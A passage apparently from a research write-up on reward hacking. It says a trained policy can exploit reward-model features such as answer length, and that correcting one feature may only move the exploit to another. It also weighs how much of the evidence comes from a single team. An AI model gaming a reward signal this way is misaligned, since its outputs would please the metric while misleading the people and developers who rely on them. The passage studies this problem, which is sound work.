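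No list can include every feature that a policy might exploit, and correcting several features at once doesn't remove this limit. Automated searches for reward-model biases can suggest candidates, but a developer still has to measure them in the trained policy's answers. Even a complete test can only show that the policy hasn't switched to exploiting another measured feature.

Much of the direct evidence also comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who ran both the penalty experiment and the best-of-N comparison. Other teams' studies of benchmark accuracy support the finding of a gap between audit scores and policy results, but they didn't test whether correcting for length moves the exploit to another feature. An independent test would repeat the penalty experiment with other reward models and reference policies, and with a penalty just strong enough to cancel the measured length bias.
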